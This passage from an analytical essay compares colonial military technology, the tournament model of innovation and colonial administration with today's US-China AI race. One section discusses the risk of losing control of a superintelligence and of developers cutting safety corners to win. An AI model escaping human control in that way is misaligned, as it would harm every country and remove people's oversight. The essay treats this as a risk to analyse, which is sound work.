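In the 1830s British soldiers carried much the same musket as they had at the battle of Blenheim in 1704. It fired two or three shots a minute, was inaccurate beyond about 100 yards, and had a flint that often failed in the rain. In 1841 a storm near Canton stopped a company of Indian soldiers from firing their muskets, and they had to be rescued by marines whose guns used percussion caps, small explosive charges that worked when wet.

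*Imperialism and War Technology* describes two later stages of improvement in guns. First, percussion caps, pointed bullets and rifled barrels made muzzle-loaders reliable and accurate. The grooves in a rifled barrel spin the bullet so that it flies straight. Then came breech-loaders, which a soldier could load from the rear while lying behind cover and which fired about ten shots a minute. The Maxim gun, which Hiram Maxim invented in 1884, used its own recoil to reload and fired about 500 shots a minute.

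The battle of Omdurman, in Sudan in 1898, allows a rough comparison between two generations of rifle. Churchill, who served in the campaign as a cavalry officer, writes in his history *The River War* that British troops with new magazine rifles stopped the first Sudanese attack at about 800 yards. Their allies, who had the single-shot Martini-Henry of the 1870s, let it come within 300 yards. The British also had more training in marksmanship, so the rifle does not explain the whole difference.

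These guns favoured the defender, but colonial armies could conquer with them because their opponents usually charged. *Imperialism and War Technology* considers these charges a major reason for the opponents' defeat. An invader could march to a place the enemy had to protect, stop, and wait for the attack.

### The telegraph

In the 1830s a letter from London took five months or more to reach Calcutta by sail. Steamers and a land crossing through Egypt cut this to about six weeks by the 1850s, and from 1870 a submarine cable could carry a message to India within hours.

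Slow communication delayed Britain in the Opium War. Its representative, Charles Elliot, agreed terms with a Chinese official in January 1841. The British government thought them too generous and dismissed him, but his replacement did not arrive until August. A government with a telegraph cable could correct its agents within days, and could send reinforcements sooner because it learned of defeats sooner.

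In *Imperialism and Technology*, Headrick counts the telegraph among the key technologies of nineteenth-century imperialism, but its effect on conquest is harder to isolate than that of steam or quinine. It didn't open closed territory, and Britain beat China without it. It probably did more to increase the number of wars a government could manage at once.

### Omdurman and the cost of a campaign

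In the 1880s the followers of Muhammad Ahmad, a religious leader who called himself the Mahdi, drove the Egyptian government out of Sudan. They destroyed an army under a British officer, William Hicks, and captured Khartoum. In 1896 Britain, which had occupied Egypt in 1882, sent an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener to retake Sudan. By then the Mahdi's successor, the Khalifa Abdullah, ruled from Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum.

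Kitchener's army for the final advance had 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, with 44 guns and 20 Maxims on land and almost as many guns and 24 Maxims on the river. The Khalifa had about 50,000 men. On 2 September 1898 they attacked across an open plain in daylight, and within five hours Kitchener had destroyed their army. Churchill puts Anglo-Egyptian losses at 482 killed or wounded, and the Khalifa's at 9,700 killed, 10,000 to 16,000 wounded and 5,000 taken prisoner. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* puts the Anglo-Egyptian dead at 48.

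Churchill also lists what the whole war cost from 1896, in Egyptian pounds, each worth slightly more than a British pound:

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | 1,181,372 | 50 percent |
| Troops, supplies and ammunition | 996,223 | 42 percent |
| Gunboats | 154,934 | 7 percent |
| Telegraph | 21,825 | 1 percent |

More than half the money went on moving the army and keeping it in touch with its base. Churchill thought Britain had never bought so much national satisfaction so cheaply. The war was cheap for British taxpayers partly because Britain paid only £800,000, about a third of the total, and Egypt paid the rest. The Chinese had similarly paid much of the cost of the Opium War.

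The tools depended on one another. The railway carried new gunboats in pieces past an unnavigable stretch of the Nile. Boats then carried 19 of the army's 21 days of supplies for the last advance. The gunboats shelled the forts and broke open the city wall. During the battle, the gunboats saved the Camel Corps, whose animals were slower on rocky ground than the men chasing them. The Maxim guns boiled away their cooling water as they fired, and soldiers had to refill some of the guns from their own water bottles.

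Away from the river, the same army could do much less. The Khalifa escaped into Kordofan, a dry region to the southwest, and in January 1899 a column of 1,604 men went after him. Its officers expected about 1,000 fighters but found a camp that had held at least 8,000. They were 125 miles from the Nile with 100 rounds per rifle and very little water, so they turned back. A second expedition, of about 7,000 men, also failed. The army killed the Khalifa only in November, after he had moved back towards the river, and it lost three men in the battle. Its rifles had been just as good in January, but it couldn't supply enough men to use them. A state with much better AI could have the same problem if it lacked the munitions or transport to act on its models' output.

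### Lanchester's square law

In 1916, the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a way to weigh a force's quality against its numbers. *A Monte Carlo Model of Lanchester's Square Law* gives a force's strength as the average effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of the number engaged. MacKay (2005) derives this rule in *Lanchester combat models* from the assumption that every soldier on each side keeps firing at an enemy he can see.

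Let B and M be the numbers of soldiers on the two sides, and b and m the number of enemies each of their soldiers puts out of action per minute. Then B falls at a rate of m × M, and M falls at a rate of b × B, so b × B² − m × M² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, only M can reach zero, so the side with B soldiers wins.

A larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more men, so its advantage grows with the square of its relative size. To win when outnumbered ten to one, a side needs soldiers who are each more than a hundred times as effective as the enemy's. Kitchener was outnumbered about two to one, so soldiers about four times as effective would have been enough for him to win.

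His actual edge was far larger. The rule gives an estimate from the losses: divide the fall in M² by the fall in B². With round figures of 26,000 men against 52,000, and 48 dead against 11,000, the edge is about 410. Churchill's army sizes and his count of enemy dead, with EBSCO's 48 Anglo-Egyptian dead, give:

(50,000² − 40,300²) ÷ (25,800² − 25,752²) ≈ 354

But this calculation treats the wounded as if they had gone on fighting. The model concerns men put out of action, which includes most of the wounded. Counting them cuts the estimate by more than three-quarters.

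| Losses counted | Edge by the square law | Edge by the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Dead only: 48 against 9,700 | 354 | 202 |
| Dead and wounded, low estimate: 482 against 19,700 | 64 | 41 |
| Dead and wounded, high estimate: 482 against 25,700 | 78 | 53 |

The last column uses Lanchester's linear law, in which strength is effectiveness times numbers, without squaring the numbers. MacKay shows why this can fit better when a few soldiers with superior weapons face a crowd. A larger crowd gives the few more targets to hit, while most of the crowd cannot use its weapons against them. Under the linear law, a side outnumbered ten to one needs only a tenfold edge in effectiveness to equal its opponent's strength, though MacKay warns that this holds early in a battle and that the smaller side may still lose later.

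At Omdurman, most of the Khalifa's men never got close enough to hurt anyone. In the square law, this counts as a lack of individual skill. They also attacked at different times. About 14,000 men made the first assault while cavalry lured another large force miles to the north. The Khalifa's reserve of 15,000 attacked later, and the northern force returned only as that attack was failing. MacKay calculates that an army fighting in three equal parts, one after another, has a third of the strength it would have if it fought together.

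The estimate also gives each soldier credit for the artillery and gunboats behind him, and for the Khalifa's decision to attack in the open. The edge was much smaller wherever these advantages were missing:

- In a charge by fewer than 400 British lancers, who fought mainly with lances and swords, 70 men were killed or wounded in two minutes. They made up about 1.5 percent of the army and suffered 15 percent of its losses.
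- One brigade, mostly Sudanese, faced seven times its number when the reserve and the northern force attacked. It was down to about three rounds per man, with the enemy 100 yards away, when a British regiment arrived to help.
- In December 1898 about 1,000 Sudanese soldiers and irregulars, with two Maxims, attacked Mahdists who were holding sandhills by the Blue Nile. They won but lost 186 killed or wounded. They killed about 12 men for each one they lost, compared with about 200 at Omdurman.

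Churchill's own account of Omdurman shows a much less certain victory than his phrase "the most signal triumph ever gained by the arms of science over barbarians" suggests. One brigade lost more than 120 men in twenty minutes, so EBSCO's statement that only the lancers' charge put Anglo-Egyptian troops in danger cannot be right.

Lanchester's rules have a mixed record in other battles. The square law closely fits recorded American troop strength over 36 days on Iwo Jima in 1945, according to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), but the basic laws fail for the tank battle of Kursk in 1943. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites an analysis of land battles in which attackers suffer more casualties as their numbers grow, the opposite of what Lanchester's equation predicts. By that analysis's formula, attackers with a two-to-one advantage lose about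 60 percent more men than attackers with equal numbers. An advantage calculated from one battle is therefore a poor guide to the next, even between the same two armies.

### Isandlwana

The Zulu victory at Isandlwana on 22 January 1879 shows how badly a better-armed force could lose. Lord Chelmsford had invaded the Zulu kingdom in southern Africa with several columns, and travelled with the central one of about 4,700 men. Before dawn that day he led much of it away to look for the Zulu army, leaving about 1,700 soldiers, roughly half of them Africans, and two field guns in a camp below Isandlwana hill. The British infantry had Martini-Henry rifles, but most of the African troops had only spears.

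About 20,000 Zulus were hidden in a valley a few miles away. They had shields, spears and many guns, most of them old. When British scouts found them, the Zulus attacked at once, spreading out on both sides to surround the camp. They killed more than 1,300 of its defenders and lost at least 1,000 of their own men.

Chelmsford's mistakes gave the Zulus their opportunity. He had divided his army, leaving just over a third of the column's men in the camp. Under the square law, they had about an eighth of the column's strength. He had also left the camp without a trench or a ring of wagons, against his own standing instructions. The defenders formed a long, thin line far in front of the tents, with gaps that widened as the Zulus went round the ends. Historians still argue whether the companies at the front ran short of ammunition. Once the line broke, the fighting was hand to hand, where a single-shot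 rifle was little better than a spear.

That afternoon and night, about 150 men at Rorke's Drift, a mission station ten miles away, held off between 3,000 and 4,000 Zulus. The defenders had the same rifles as the force at Isandlwana and were outnumbered more than twenty to one, compared with about twelve to one there. But they fought from behind walls of grain bags and biscuit boxes, which protected them on every side and kept the attackers at a distance. The Zulus were tired and hungry after a long march, but that alone hardly explains the opposite result.

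The Zulus won at Isandlwana mainly with the spear. Connections notes Headrick's view that guns sometimes replaced better weapons because they let fighters stay farther from the enemy. A Zulu army that relied on its old muskets and kept its distance would have fought the kind of battle the British wanted.

Britain's defeat did not save the Zulu kingdom. The news took twenty days to reach London because South Africa still had no telegraph cable to Europe, but Britain then sent thousands of reinforcements. In July Chelmsford formed more than 5,000 men into a hollow square near the Zulu capital, Ulundi, and beat an army of at least 15,000 with fewer than 20 British dead. The Zulus could not replace the men they had lost as quickly as Britain could. Ethiopia's victory over Italy at Adwa in 1896 had a more lasting result, partly because the Ethiopians had modern guns too.

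### Was technology necessary?

Headrick was replying to historians who had written mostly about motives when he claimed that technology was necessary but not sufficient. In *Imperialism and Technology*, he complains that these historians took Europe's ability to conquer for granted. Some, like J. A. Hobson, blamed investors seeking places to put their money. Robinson and Gallagher stressed strategy and local crises, such as the revolt that led Britain to occupy Egypt in 1882.

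The Niger expeditions support Headrick's argument. British officials, traders and missionaries wanted to enter West Africa long before 1854, but deaths from fever repeatedly drove them back. Curtin calls the medical reforms a "permissive factor" and argues that the history of tropical Africa would have been very different without them. Politics also mattered, because in his account the government that recalled the 1841 expedition already disliked such ventures and used the death rate as an excuse.

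The timing of conquest weakens the argument. Europeans had river steamers by the 1830s and an effective dose of quinine by the 1850s, yet they seized most of tropical Africa after 1880. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns arrived closer to that date, but they do not explain why particular governments acted when they did. The British already had breech-loaders, machine guns, steamers and the telegraph in 1885, when they failed to save Khartoum and left most of Sudan to the Mahdists. By 1898 they had better guns, a railway deep into the country and Egyptian money to spend, and a French expedition was heading for the upper Nile.

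Local politics also affected the result. More than two-thirds of Kitchener's regular troops were Egyptian or Sudanese. About 2,500 irregulars also joined him, many of them from the Jaalin, a people the Khalifa had treated brutally. The day before the battle, the irregulars captured a fortified village across the river, and Churchill describes them as driven by revenge. In Mexico, too, people had joined the invader because their ruler had treated them cruelly.

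Headrick answers historians who emphasize motive by arguing that a technological advantage is itself a motive for imperialism, because people are tempted to use power once they have it. If he is right, technology and motive overlap as explanations, because cheaper conquest may have made governments want colonies that they had previously thought not worth the trouble. But any conquest that followed an invention could then count as evidence for his theory, whatever the government's reasons.

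The claim that industrial technology was necessary is too strong for colonial conquest in general. France took much of Algeria, and Britain took the Punjab, before either army had breech-loading guns. The claim is more plausible for tropical Africa, where disease had defeated almost every earlier attempt at conquest, and for the speed and low cost of the later wars. Governments would probably have fought some of those wars even if they had cost more, but Britain's decision to abandon Sudan in 1885 suggests that they would have refused to fight others.

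## How rivalry among leading states widens their lead over everyone else

The East India Company beat Indian armies with muskets and drill that European rulers had developed to fight one another. Hoffman built his explanation of European conquest on this kind of spillover. Gunpowder came from China, and armies across Eurasia used it skilfully, so he asked why western Europeans improved it faster and for longer than anyone else. Eighteenth-century India had plenty of war too, so competition alone could not explain the difference. He argued that Europe's rulers were in an unusual kind of tournament that led them to spend enormous sums on the same weapons for centuries.

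### The tournament model

Two rulers can fight over a prize worth P, which may be territory, trade or glory. A ruler who enters pays a fixed cost, b, to set up an army or navy and the taxes to support it. He then mobilises resources, z, and each unit costs him c. This is a political cost, which is high if his taxpayers or nobles resist. His chance of winning is his share of the resources on both sides, so ruler 1 can expect to gain:

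P × z₁ ÷ (z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

Each ruler adds resources until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For ruler 1 this happens when P × z₂ ÷ (z₁ + z₂)² = c₁, and for ruler 2 when P × z₁ ÷ (z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding the two equations gives the total that they mobilise:

z₁ + z₂ = P ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

Suppose ruler 2 has the higher costs. He can expect to at least break even, and so will fight, only if:

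P ÷ b ≥ (1 + c₂ ÷ c₁)²

Otherwise he stays at home, and ruler 1 wins the prize by paying only the fixed cost. War therefore occurs only when the prize is large compared with that fixed cost and the rivals can mobilise resources about equally easily.

Take a prize of 100, a fixed cost of 10, and a leader who pays 1 for each unit of resources.

| Rival's cost per unit | Leader mobilises | Rival mobilises | Total |
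|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two evenly matched rulers spend a total of 70, including fixed costs. In the last row, the rival would lose 6 on average by fighting, so he stays out. This leaves the leader as a hegemon who spends only 10. He is richer and safer than either matched ruler, but he learns nothing about war.

Hoffman adds learning by treating each unit of resources spent as one random draw from a range of possible improvements in weapons or tactics, from 0 to a. If F(x) is the probability that a single draw is no better than x, the probability that the best of Z draws is no better than x is F(x)^Z, which shrinks as Z grows. Those who spend more therefore tend to find bigger improvements, up to the limit, a, set by existing knowledge.

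Suppose that ten units of resources buy one draw, and that all improvements between 0 and 10 percent are equally likely. The matched rivals get five draws per war, and the best of the five is an improvement of 8.3 percent on average. If both sides copy it before the next war, ten wars make their weapons about 2.2 times as good, while the hegemon's stay the same. The numbers are invented, but they show why repeated war matters to Hoffman's argument. Extra draws within one war soon add little, but improvements compound from one war to the next.

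He concludes that gunpowder weapons would keep improving only under four conditions:

1. Rulers fight often.
2. They spend heavily and consistently on war.
3. They spend the money on gunpowder weapons, and not mainly on older ones such as mounted archers.
4. Little stops them from adopting improvements, including their enemies'.

Between 1500 and 1800, only western Europe met all four conditions for long. Its rulers grew up expecting to win glory in war, and the kings of the major powers rarely lost their thrones when they lost a foreign war, so they stood to gain more from victory than to lose from defeat.

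### Prices, firing rates and the states that fell behind

Hoffman tested the model on weapon prices from England, France and Germany. If a gun becomes cheaper relative to the labour and materials that go into it, gunmakers must have become more productive. He found that from the late Middle Ages to the eighteenth century, cannon, handguns and gunpowder fell in price relative to other manufactured goods. The fall in prices understates the progress because the guns also improved.

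His figures for the French infantry reflect how weapons were used as well as how they were made. Between 1600 and 1750, the number of successful shots per infantryman rose by about 1.5 percent a year, or roughly ninefold. That rate is normal for a modern economy, but very few industries came near it before 1800. Flintlocks and paper cartridges sped up loading, and the bayonet let armies replace their pikemen with more musketeers. Shots per man are an imperfect measure of fighting power, though, because they leave out accuracy.

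Each of the other gunpowder powers failed at least one of the conditions:

- **China** was at war about as often as France between 1500 and 1799, 56 percent of the time by Hoffman's count. But without its wars against the nomads to the north the figure is 3 percent. Early guns were of limited use against horsemen who had no cities to besiege. China also taxed lightly. In 1776 it collected about 8 grams of silver per person, compared with 61 in France and 180 in England.
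- **Japan** improved its firearms quickly during the civil wars of the sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country around 1600 they had no rival at home, and the improvement stopped.
- **India** had frequent wars in the eighteenth century, but its rulers struggled to raise revenue, and fights within ruling families made the prize less secure. They adopted new weapons without leading in their development.
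- **The Ottomans** fought often and used gunpowder well, but their tax revenue was low and they also had to pay for cavalry and galleys.

The Japanese case is the most convincing, because the same country innovated while it was divided and stopped once it was united. India is a harder case for Hoffman, because he needs political costs to explain its failure. Nobody can observe those costs directly, so he risks inferring them from the failure itself.

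Reviewing the book, the economic historian Eloranta (2016) found the argument persuasive on the whole but noted that the data outside Europe are sporadic. He mainly objects that Hoffman neglects how rulers paid for their wars. The Dutch and the British borrowed from their own merchants at low interest, which gave them a huge advantage by the end of the eighteenth century. The model can represent this by giving a state with good credit a lower c, but it doesn't explain where good credit came from. Eloranta also thinks natural resources helped decide who won, and he doubts Hoffman's suggestion that military progress contributed to the Industrial Revolution, since money spent on guns may have crowded out other investment.

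Sharman raises a deeper objection by denying that military innovations from Europe's wars explain its early expansion overseas. If he is right, the tournament model may explain why European guns improved but still explain little about conquest before 1800. The two views are easier to reconcile for later wars, because by the time of the Opium Wars China had fallen far enough behind in military technology for the gap to matter under either view.

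### Falling behind without being a target

The two rivals in the model compete only with each other, but a third state that stays out falls behind both of them, even if neither rival has given it any thought. Spain had fought in Italy and Granada before it fought in Mexico, and nobody improved the musket in order to conquer Bengal. The rivals also stay close to each other, because each copies the other. A war between two equal powers can therefore leave the balance between them almost unchanged while greatly widening their lead over everyone else.

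Rivalry among European states is a weaker explanation for their lead in the nineteenth century. Shallow-draft gunboats were useful mainly on rivers like the Yangtze, and naval doctors in West Africa worked out their dose of quinine for use there. Europe's great powers also fought each other less after 1815. Hoffman argues that they kept spending in peacetime, while science raised the limit on what they could discover with that money. That armed peace is a better parallel for AI than the wars of Louis XIV, since today's rivals also compete by spending on research.

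### Who has the money, chips and models

The United States and China lead in AI by a wide margin, but they are far from evenly matched. The investment figures and the American and Chinese model counts below come from The Next Web (2026), which took them from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022.

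| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | United Kingdom, 2024: $4.5 billion |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72 percent | about 10 percent | about 18 percent |
| Notable new models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France and the United Kingdom 1 each |

The British investment figure comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. The model counts for other countries come from Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, which gives China 31 models instead of 30. Private investment figures make China look weaker than it is because they leave out government spending. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that the Chinese government spent $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology combined.

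Training the largest models is even more concentrated. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The total excludes models with no compute estimate, so it doesn't cover all AI training.

Other countries are closer to the leaders in research talent and AI use. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, which leaves about 31 percent elsewhere. The Council also cites a Microsoft report in which the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest rates of generative AI use in late 2025, while the United States ranked twenty-fourth. A country can evidently use AI heavily without building the leading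 models, although it then depends on those who build them.

### Has the contest widened the gap?

The United States has widened its lead over third countries in compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters. It attributed the change largely to the dominance of big technology companies, most of them American. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

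The trend continued in the first half of 2026, when the United States acquired 78 percent of new AI compute, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. If China's share stayed near 10 percent, the rest of the world got about 12 percent, down from an average of 18 percent since 2022.

Even if countries' shares of compute stayed constant, the absolute gap between them would grow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. A country that buys 1 percent of a growing total gets more chips each year, but its gap with the leader grows just as fast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5 percent of the world's compute, China 15 percent, and all other countries outside the United States 11 percent. That would leave the United States with about 69 percent. Among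 the countries behind it, only China would gain ground.

It is less clear that rivalry between the United States and China caused any of this. Hoffman's model predicts heavy spending when rivals are evenly matched, but the United States has acquired about seven times as much compute as China. In the model, a side that can mobilise only a seventh as much as its rival should stay out unless the prize is worth at least 64 times the cost of entry, compared with four times for equal rivals. China may think the prize is that large. It may also want something cheaper than first place, or be able to copy enough to stay close at low cost. Its best models were less than three percentage points behind the best American ones in the performance comparison that The Next Web cites, after a year in which American firms invested 23 times as much private money as Chinese firms.

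American companies are much better matched with one another. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, according to Data Party THU. The companies also pay for most of the competition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American government contracts and grants for AI at a total of $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, a small fraction of what private investors spent in 2025 alone. So the rivalry among a few American firms is probably the tournament that best fits Hoffman's conditions, and those firms might have pulled ahead of Germany and Japan even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry with China matters more for policy. American politicians use it to argue for lighter regulation, and it is the reason for export controls on chips.

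The United States used those controls to restrict China's supply of advanced chips, so China's small share is partly deliberate and not just a by-product of rivalry. Most of the countries in the right-hand column of the table simply bought less. A few of them are also harder to leave behind than any outsider was in Hoffman's tournament, because the leaders need them. Plants in Taiwan, for example, package nearly all advanced AI chips.

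### The case for racing, and three risks

Many people in Washington want the United States to widen its lead. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger case in 2024. He feared that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make a dictatorship permanent. He argued that a comfortable American lead would prevent China from building it first. The lead would also let American developers slow down to make their systems safe without falling behind, and let Washington negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

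In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that such a race is dangerous in three ways. The simplest is that the United States may lose, since at most one side can win. A country that turns AI into a race for supremacy also gives its rival a reason to try harder.

Another danger is war. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and some governments might let machines make part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Unlike missiles or aircraft, AI capability is hard to count, so both sides could believe they were ahead. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues admit there are strong reasons for restraint, above all that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They still think a race would make a crisis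 over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, because so many advanced chips are made there.

The danger they take most seriously is losing control of AI altogether. A powerful system is quicker to build without regard for safety, so in a close race, whoever takes less care has an advantage. The race also takes time and money away from safety research and makes the rivals less willing to share what they learn. Even if most developers are careful, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone.

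Rendall and colleagues object mostly to Aschenbrenner's assumptions. He assumes that China will stand by while the United States pulls ahead, and will then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without inflicting more harm than Americans would accept. He also assumes that the American government would use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. These are good objections to a sprint for dominance, but they are weaker against the narrower claim that a developer with a lead of several months has time for more safety testing than one with a rival right behind it.

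Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies that have a stake in it. Their evidence about China is mostly its public behaviour, which a government could control to hide secret plans. But if they are right, American talk of a race could start one. And if firms are the main competitors, an understanding between Washington and Beijing would remove only part of the pressure to cut corners.

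Nothing in colonial history closely resembles a superintelligence escaping human control. Conquerors did lose control of people they had armed, as Britain did when much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, but those soldiers had their own grievances and loyalties before Britain armed them, and the weapons themselves had no aims. A new gun that failed might kill its crew or lead to a defeat, but the survivors could fix it before the next war. Hoffman's account of learning by doing depends on this chance to try again. It also assumes that one of the contestants wins the prize, whereas an escaped superintelligence could leave both rivals, and all the countries that never entered the race, with nothing.

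## Governing with a technological lead

Hoffman's tournament ends when one side wins the prize, but a conqueror still has to collect taxes, settle disputes and keep order. These tasks require local knowledge that an army can win without, such as who owns which field, who is sheltering a rebel and whose word the neighbours will accept. In *Imperialism and Technology*, Headrick calls it a paradox that superior technology gives its owners more power over nature without necessarily giving them power over people who lack it.

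### How so few officials ruled so many people

The Indian Civil Service ran the districts of British India and filled most of the senior posts above them. According to Ewing's *Administering India*, it never had more than 1,200 officers, and they were overwhelmingly British until the twentieth century. Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of official. Macmillan's *The Evolution of British Rule* gives fewer than 3,500 top officials in 1900, and Open's *The Un-Indian Civil Service* gives 4,000 Britons in civil government in 1931, alongside 60,000 in the army and police.

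| Officials counted | Number | People for each official |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Civil Service, at its largest | 1,200 | about 250,000 |
| Top officials in India, 1900 | under 3,500 | over 85,000 |
| Britons in India's civil government, 1931 | 4,000 | about 75,000 |
| Administrators in Nigeria, about 1937 | 353 | about 56,000 |

The Indian ratios are based on a population of 300 million. According to Scroll.in, there were about 400 district officers, usually men in their twenties, and each ruled over a million people. With a population of 300 million, the average would be lower, at about 750,000, but still enormous.

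These men relied on local intermediaries, the people and rulers of a conquered society who fight, govern or collect taxes for the conqueror. Indian clerks kept the files, and Indian police made most of the arrests. In much of the country, a village accountant recorded who farmed each field and what they owed. Princes continued to rule about two-fifths of the land under British supervision.

European rule in Africa was just as short of staff. In the late 1930s, barely 3,000 British, French and Belgian administrators governed nearly 90 million Africans across 33 colonies, according to Richens (2009) in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*. Nigeria had 353 administrators for 19.9 million people. If each had spent 2,000 hours a year dealing with Nigerians one at a time, each Nigerian would have had about two minutes a year. The ratio ranged from one administrator for about 5,800 people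 in the French Congo to one for about 203,000 in Niger. The Niger figure is rough because Richens had to estimate it from how France distributed its officials in 1921.

The British governed through existing chiefs, courts and land customs, a system they called indirect rule. Frederick Lugard made it a doctrine in Northern Nigeria, where Muslim emirs already had judges and tax collectors. Richens argues that, whatever their theories, French and Belgian officials did much the same because they had so few staff. After conquering West Africa, the French even tolerated slavery there because they needed the support of African elites. By one measure, customary courts still heard more than 90 percent of Nigeria's cases in 1955.

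Indirect rule limited what the rulers could change. Once officials had recognised custom as law, Africans could argue with them about what the custom was, which hindered British attempts to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land. One official in Ghana complained that manufacturing new traditions had become "a rural industry". Times Higher Education's *Masters of all they surveyed?*, a review of a history of British colonial administrators, concludes that most colonial governments could do little beyond keeping law and order, and did not even exploit their colonies' resources effectively.

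The system worked worst where there were no chiefs to rule through. In southeastern Nigeria the British appointed "warrant chiefs" among people who had governed themselves without chiefs. In 1929 an agent of one warrant chief began counting people and livestock to improve the government's records. Few people thought he had any right to ask for this information, and local women believed the count was preparation for taxing women. Tens of thousands of women joined protests against the chiefs and their courts, and soldiers and police killed about 50 women.

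Richens also finds that colonies with more administrators per head grew faster after independence, particularly where African states had been weak before conquest. One more administrator per 100,000 people was associated with about 0.13 percentage points more growth a year in colonies with an average level of earlier state-building. He suggests that where administrators were few, Africans were left to compete for land and office through disputes over custom. The data cannot prove this, because they cover only about 30 countries and there are many other possible causes.

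### The telegraph and the rebellion of 1857

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut and marched on Delhi. Macmillan lists their grievances as high taxes, the recruitment of low-caste men, and rifle cartridges greased with cow and pig fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims. The revolt soon spread across northern and central India.

When Indian soldiers revolted in May 1857, the East India Company had about 4,000 miles of telegraph line. On 11 May two operators in Delhi sent a warning north before they fled their office. It reached Lahore, in the Punjab, where British commanders disarmed their Indian regiments on 13 May, before the men could join the revolt. The Punjab stayed largely under British control and supplied much of the army that retook Delhi in September. Many of those soldiers were Sikhs and Punjabi Muslims who had little sympathy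 for the Bengal regiments, which had helped the Company conquer the Punjab eight years before.

The telegraph let the British act first in one important province, but it hadn't helped them foresee the revolt. Officers knew that soldiers were angry about the cartridges, which one regiment had refused in February, but most officers didn't understand how far the anger went. Rebels destroyed hundreds of miles of line once the fighting began. There was no cable to Britain, so the news took about six weeks to reach London, and reinforcements took months to arrive. Fast messages also couldn't make up for a lack of local support. In Awadh, a kingdom that the Company had annexed the year before, landholders and peasants joined the soldiers, and the British didn't regain control until 1858.

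Britain responded to the 1857 rebellion by using more technology and treating its intermediaries more carefully. It ended Company rule, stopped annexing princely states and courted the princes and large landowners. By 1900 India had about 25,000 miles of railway, which could carry troops to a revolt in days. The government took regular censuses from the 1870s, and officials in Bengal were among the first to identify people by their fingerprints. Indians still did nearly all the counting and recording. Macmillan notes that the British mixed less with the Indian elite after 1857 and behaved more like an occupying army, yet they ruled for another ninety years. Their rule could survive some ignorance of India as long as enough Indians found it worthwhile to work for them.

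### Air control in Iraq

By the early twentieth century, more of the people Europeans had conquered were getting modern guns and learning to fight European armies. In Headrick's account, aircraft seemed likely to restore the advantage that the colonial powers were losing on the ground.

Britain took Iraq from the Ottoman Empire during the First World War. A revolt in 1920 tied down about 100,000 British and Indian soldiers and cost about £40 million, which the government could not afford to spend every year. Winston Churchill, by then colonial secretary, accepted the Royal Air Force's offer to police Iraq from the air, and the RAF took command in October 1922 with eight squadrons. When a tribe refused to pay its taxes or hand over a fugitive, aircraft dropped warnings and then bombed its villages and livestock until the tribe gave in.

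British military spending in Iraq fell from more than £20 million in 1921–22 to a few million pounds annually later in the decade. Aircraft made much of this possible, but the drop overstates their contribution. The starting figure includes the cost of a large army that Britain was already withdrawing after the revolt. The government of Faisal, the Arab king Britain installed in 1921, also took on more of the work and expense. Armoured cars and locally recruited soldiers did much of the policing that aircraft could not do.

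Pilots could not tell from the air which village had hidden a fugitive, so the air force stationed intelligence officers in the districts, where they learned Arabic or Kurdish and got to know the sheikhs. In the Kurdish north, aircraft repeatedly bombed the town of Sulaymaniyah, but the government needed ground troops to hold it because the rebel leader Sheikh Mahmud, who did not give up until 1931, kept coming back.

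Iraq became independent in 1932, with a treaty that let Britain keep its air bases. In 1941, after a coup brought a hostile government to power, Britain had to invade again. Air control let Britain punish disobedience cheaply, but people had little reason to prefer British rule once the aircraft had gone.

### Treaties, customs and debt

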